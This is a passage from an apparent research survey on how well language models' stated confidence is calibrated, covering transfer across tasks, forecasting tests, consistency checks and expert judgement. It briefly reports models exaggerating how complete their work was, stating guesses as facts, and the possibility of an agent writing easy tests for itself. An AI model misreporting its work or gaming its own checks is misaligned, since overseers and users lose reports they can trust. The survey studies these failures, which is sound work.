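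This doesn't contradict Yax and colleagues, because Kapoor and colleagues showed their models the answer before asking about it and did not compare confidence with concentration. The models' confidence may have reflected whether the answer matched the one they strongly favored. That kind of confidence would carry over to new subjects but still miss shared misconceptions.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence on academic, mathematical and trivia questions. Calibration and discrimination also improved on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, but by less than on new questions from the datasets used in training. The confidence targets used in training were based on how often a model gave its most common answer,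 adjusted to match average accuracy, so a mistake the model always repeated got a high target.

In the same study, training a model to state its confidence did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on that choice did not reliably make its stated confidence more accurate. This second result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model has a general sense of when it is wrong, because a person with a good sense of their own knowledge could do both tasks. Training on the two tasks together brought broader gains.

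Other groups trained on one kind of task and tested on a very different one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics, reports calibration on SimpleQA that rivals Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and calls calibration a transferable "meta-skill". The model got very few SimpleQA questions right, so lower confidence on every question could explain the improvement, as it did for o3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper also reports good discrimination, which partly answers this objection. *CALIBER* (2026) also trained on mathematics and improved calibration on trivia and graduate-level science, but treats SimpleQA as a more extreme change of task that needs separate interpretation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to forecast news events and found better calibration on SimpleQA and two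 academic tests.

In several other cases, calibration failed to carry over. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), the best training method on trivia lost its advantage on biomedical questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. RLCR, which rewards well-calibrated confidence, still had a calibration error of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions. Transfer can also depend on direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction fitted to GSM8K improved calibration on a harder set of mathematics problems, but one fitted to the harder set generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

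Probes on fixed activations have transferred particularly poorly to other tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks relied on largely different features, and that combining several probes did not fix this. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on common misconceptions had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets, depending on the model. Training on several sets at once raised Mistral 7B's AUROC by 0.42 on one unfamiliar set and 0.33 on another.

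Broad training also helped with agents. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a predictor on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for agents. The predictor's calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best predictor trained on GAIA itself. Varied examples may teach a more general signal. Or they may only make test questions more likely to resemble something in the training data, in which case the benefit would fade on tasks unlike any of the examples.

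Even when the ranking of answers by confidence carries over to a new task, the probabilities often need adjusting. *TRACE* (2026) trained a confidence predictor on three tasks, tested it on a fourth, and found that its rankings transferred better than its probabilities. The Brier score worsened most when the model's accuracy on the new task was very different from its accuracy on the training tasks. The paper's main method avoids this problem by using a small set of graded answers from the new task, but an open-ended task has none.

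### Why every test ends at a checkable task

Researchers can measure calibration on a new task only if they can reliably judge whether the answers are correct, which makes the task checkable. They have therefore measured transfer only between checkable tasks, and any claim that it extends to tasks without an answer key is an inference.

The difficulty of grading answers limits the choice of test material. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* began with about 745,000 computer-generated forecasting questions and kept 7% of them. The first filter removed 60%, most often because the news article did not clearly settle the answer. The paper leaves out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) mostly uses short questions because they are practical to mark, though it notes that many real tasks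 need longer answers. Its test of long answers uses biographies, whose claims a program can check one at a time.

Kapoor and colleagues came closest to testing calibration on uncheckable tasks when they included questions with no known answer. Their trained models gave these questions lower confidence than an untrained method did. But low confidence is the agreed correct response to such questions, so the models' confidence could still be checked. The test cannot show whether a model is right to give 80% confidence to a piece of advice.

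If calibration learned on trivia fails to carry over to biomedicine, that is good evidence against a general skill, because advice and research are presumably even further from trivia. Successful transfer is weaker evidence for a general skill, because checkable tasks share the features that make a model's strong preference for one answer informative. Such a preference usually means that the model has learned the fact when a question has one well-documented answer, but when a user asks for advice, it may only mean that most writers recommend the same thing.

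When a task has many good answers, a capable model may not strongly favor any one of them. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in programming, where any program that passes the tests counts as right. As models grew, the spread of a model's answers became a worse guide to its success, apparently because larger models wrote a greater variety of working programs. Answer spread is the signal that carries over best between factual tests, but on open-ended tasks it could make a model seem either more or less likely to succeed than it is.

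Good results on checkable questions could also make errors on other tasks more harmful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) warns that people may trust a model more readily once its stated confidence is well calibrated, so its remaining errors on unfamiliar inputs do more harm than the same errors from a visibly overconfident model.

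## What can be tested without an answer key?

When a task has no answer key, researchers can wait for later events to show whether the model was right, check whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, replace the open-ended goal with a checkable event, or ask people to judge the work. Each approach can expose unjustified confidence, but none can prove that a model's confidence in its advice or research is well calibrated.

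### Forecasts that events will settle

If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, nobody can check the forecast when it is made, but it can be scored in the usual ways by July. Brier scores are also easier to compare on forecasts than on factual questions, because the uncertainty term is the same for all forecasters who predict the same events.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, while always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The paper compares this with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who have Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 and an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05. But the human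 figures come from earlier research on other questions, and equally skilled forecasters get lower Brier scores on easier questions.

A test of 300 questions is also too small to confirm calibration as good as the superforecasters'. On 300 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06 by chance, if its forecasts were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and sorted into ten bins.

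*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. Agents search the news, a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts, and a statistical correction adjusts the probabilities. The result shows what a model can do inside such a system, but doesn't establish that the model's own stated probabilities are accurate. Both studies date from late 2025, so current models may do better, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable models forecast worse in the cases that matter most.

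*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a smaller model to correct a language model's forecasts. The smaller model replaces a single probability with a Beta distribution, which describes how firm the probability is. Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both average 60%, but their typical spreads are 15 and 5 percentage points, respectively. The corrected forecasts were generally better calibrated than those from other methods. However, one yes-or-no outcome can't show which spread was justified, because both distributions give the event a 60% chance. This may be why the researchers trained the smaller model on human forecasts as well as outcomes.

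The main limit of forecasting tests is delay, since a model that makes a ten-year forecast will be obsolete by the time the forecast can be scored. LifeEval avoids the wait by using life tables, but few subjects have such tables. Another option is pastcasting, which tests a model on events that have already happened but gives it only information from before them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) cites one such benchmark, *Bench to the Future* (2025).

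Pastcasting is vulnerable to leaks, because the model may have seen the outcome in its training data or in a search result with the wrong date. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to each of 100 forecasts and 60 are right. Its Brier score is 0.24. If leaks let it answer 20 of the questions correctly with 99% confidence, and its confidence and accuracy on the other 80 stay at 60%, its score improves to 0.19. That is within the range reported for superforecasters, although the model is no better at forecasting.

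Forecasts can also be less independent than they look, since one election may settle dozens of questions. Some questions are never resolved. For example, if a tenant follows a model's advice and loses a dispute, nobody learns what would have happened with different advice.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

A researcher can find some errors without knowing the outcome, because a model's probabilities have to be consistent with one another. If a model gives event A a 60% chance, and gives event B a 70% chance if A happens, it should give a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) that both happen. If it gives 60% instead, at least one of its three figures is wrong.

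Such a contradiction would let a bettor make a certain profit from a model that traded at its own prices:

1. The bettor sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen, for 60 cents.
2. The bettor buys a ticket that pays 70 cents if A happens, for 42 cents.
3. If A happens, the bettor spends those 70 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if B happens too.

Unless A and B both happen, the two remaining tickets are worthless. If both events happen, the bettor collects $1 and owes $1, so the bettor keeps 18 cents either way.

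A contradiction can also reveal the minimum size of an error. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will fail. If the true chance of passing is q, the errors are 0.70 − q and 0.50 − (1 − q). They add up to 0.20 whatever q is, so at least one figure is too high by 10 points or more, though the test doesn't show which one.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal judgements. Even a chess engine that plays better than any human gave conflicting values to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit a bettor could make by exploiting them.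 Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This could help a researcher guess, before the events happen, which of two forecasters is better, but the correlation doesn't show how far any particular probability is off.

A model's probabilities must be consistent for all of them to be right, but they can be calibrated without being consistent, because calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. Suppose that for each of 100 pairs of events, a model gives a 60% probability to A, to B given A, and to both happening. A happens in 75 cases, and B also happens in 45 of those, so 60% is accurate for B given A. It is also accurate for the other two kinds of claim taken together, since 75 claims about A and 45 about both events are true, or 120 of 200. The model is therefore calibrated on this set, but it contradicts itself on every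 pair, because its probabilities for A and for B given A imply a 36% chance of both, not 60%. A consistency test can detect this contradiction even though the ECE is zero.

A model can pass a consistency test and still be poorly calibrated. If it assigns a probability of 90% to A, 90% to B given A, and 81% to both, its answers are consistent because 90% of 90% is 81%, even if A happens only one time in ten. Someone who reasons soundly from a false belief will pass every test of this kind.

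### Does confidence follow the meaning of the answer?

Rewording tests use a similar idea. Confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should usually change when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, applied three tests of this kind to nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on short factual questions:

- **Reworded prompt:** they varied the instructions and measured how much confidence in the answer moved.
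- **Reworded answer:** they sampled ten answers and compared the model's confidence in those with the same meaning.
- **Different answer:** they measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

In the first two tests, a score of 1 means that confidence did not change. The third has no fixed target, but a higher score means that confidence responded more strongly to a change of meaning. The table gives averages over the nine models. The trained classifier is a separate small model that estimates whether an answer is right.

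| Source of confidence | Reworded prompt | Reworded answer | Different answer | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |
| Token probabilities, normalised | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| Stated confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
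| Trained classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |

Stated confidence changed very little when an answer was reworded, but it also hardly changed when the answer's meaning did. When asked which organ an egg cell leaves shortly before fertilisation, GPT-4o stated 90% confidence in the right answer, the ovary, and 90% or 100% in a wrong one, the fallopian tube. P(True) was 100% for the ovary and 0% for the fallopian tube. Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. For one correct answer about a children's television programme, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% across seven wordings of the request.

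The trained classifier had the best Brier score, but its confidence changed less than random numbers did when the answer was replaced with a different one. Xia and colleagues show how this can happen by simulating a method that bases its confidence on each question's actual difficulty and ignores the answer. This method gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it scores zero on the third test because it gives every answer to a question the same confidence. Such a test could therefore help detect a model that has only learned which questions it tends to get wrong.

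Some of the low scores are less worrying because Platt scaling squeezed the token probabilities into a narrower range, which shrinks every difference, while the random numbers used the whole range from 0 to 1. The third test also ignores the direction of a change. When Mistral Large named the genre of the television comedy *Amen*, its P(True) was 3% for "R&B" and 75% for "Drama". Both answers were marked wrong, yet the difference produced a high score of 0.72.

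The comparison of prompts was uneven too. The researchers reworded the request for confidence when they tested stated confidence, but they reworded the request for an answer when they tested the other methods. When they reworded the request for an answer for all the methods, stated confidence scored 0.968 and was steadier than P(True).

None of the three tests requires knowing the right answer, which makes them attractive for open-ended tasks. But they still require judging which answers mean the same thing. GPT-4o did this for the short factual answers, but it would be much harder for two essays. When a task has many good answers, a model may also be right to have the same confidence in different answers. For example, a model asked to name a French river should be equally confident in the Seine and the Loire.

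### Replacing the goal with an event

Researchers can sometimes replace an open-ended goal with a checkable event. For example, they can ask a coding agent for the probability that its program will pass a set of tests, rather than whether the program is good. This measures what Hu and colleagues call metacognitive calibration. An overconfident agent skips tools it needs, while an underconfident one wastes time on tools it doesn't need.

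*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chance of success. Most models were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

In scientific work, probabilities can be checked against laboratory results. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a set of 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and asked for the probability that each would assemble correctly. Using reasoning alone, the model separated working shells from failures better than a standard protein model did. The published score is an AUROC, which measures only this separation. Anthropic could also have used the same probabilities and results to report whether shells given an 80% chance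 assembled 80% of the time.

Another of the company's tests uses problems that its engineers have already solved. The model gets the code, logs and messages from before the solution and has to find the cause. A judge model then compares its diagnosis with the engineers'. This is pastcasting applied to engineering, and adding a confidence figure to each diagnosis would turn the exercise into a calibration test.

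The event chosen for testing calibration may leave out what matters most. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 programs a 90% chance of passing its tests, and 90 pass, but the software's maintainers would accept only 60. The 90% figure is calibrated for passing the tests but 30 points too high as a probability that the work is acceptable. Asking for the probability that a reviewer will accept the work comes closer to the goal, but then the agent is predicting the reviewer's judgment, mistakes included.

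Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can also influence the event it is predicting. If it writes its own tests, it can make them easy, so someone else should control the check. As with factual answers, the score has to reward success, not just accurate confidence.

Models may do best on tasks with clear checks. The research group METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong where it could get plentiful, objective feedback. It was below expert level on the two tests that needed the most judgement and open-ended reasoning. Its record on checkable work could therefore make it look better at other work than it is. In everyday use at Anthropic, the model often exaggerated how complete its work was and stated guesses as facts when they were easy to check.

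### What experts notice

Experts can judge qualities, such as novelty, that no later event will settle. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants used the model on demanding biology exercises, and most said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But Anthropic judged the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. The model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was, and it cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

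Expert testers had already found the same weakness in the previous version, Mythos 5.1, which gave optimistic plans and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. Users who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while others went on to rely on them. The testers used a version without the usual refusals, which may have made these problems worse.

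"Calibrated" has a looser meaning in these findings than elsewhere in the subject. The findings rest on expert judgement that the model's claims were too strong, not on a comparison of stated probabilities with outcomes, so they don't measure how large the error is. They are still useful evidence because they concern open-ended work directly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the model that leads the AA-Omniscience test of recall also misjudges whether an idea is new.

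Researchers could make part of the novelty problem checkable by asking a model for the probability that a specialist will find a given idea in an earlier publication, then having the specialist search. A failed search would not prove that the idea was new. Its importance would still be a matter of judgement, and the experts in *TASTE* often disagreed on such judgements.

### Whether hedging helps readers find errors

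Another test is whether expressing a model's confidence in the text helps readers decide which answers to reject, as it should if the confidence is informative. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Justified or Just Convincing?* on questions with known answers. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without seeing the explanation. They then calculate the share of each group that readers judge correctly with the explanation, and average the four shares with equal weight. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

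The researchers ranked responses by the model's confidence, using token probabilities, stated confidence or P(True). They had a model rewrite the least confident ones to sound unsure without changing their conclusions, and varied the share rewritten from none to all. If low confidence identified errors, readers should have done best when only some responses were hedged. Instead, they usually did best when none or all were hedged, and the improvement was typically below 0.02.

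One explanation is that hedging makes readers more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. If it leads them to reject an extra 10% of the answers in every group, they catch an extra 10% of the wrong answers but lose 10% of the right ones, and the average doesn't change.

Three language models served as the readers in this experiment. In a separate check, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 mathematics problems, and the model readers agreed with them moderately well. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. They did not read hedged responses, so the study does not show whether hedging would help people. In the work on linguistic calibration, though, human readers made better predictions from texts by a model trained to express its confidence.

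Outside information helped more than hedging. On factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. On mathematics, pointing out where a response disagreed with the model's other attempts raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083.

Readers may also become less reliable judges as models improve. Readers who saw no explanation accepted some wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Explanations from Tulu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, led readers to reject 71.7% of these answers after the model's supervised fine-tuning, but 60.2% after its preference tuning. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to write some of the least helpful explanations for spotting errors.
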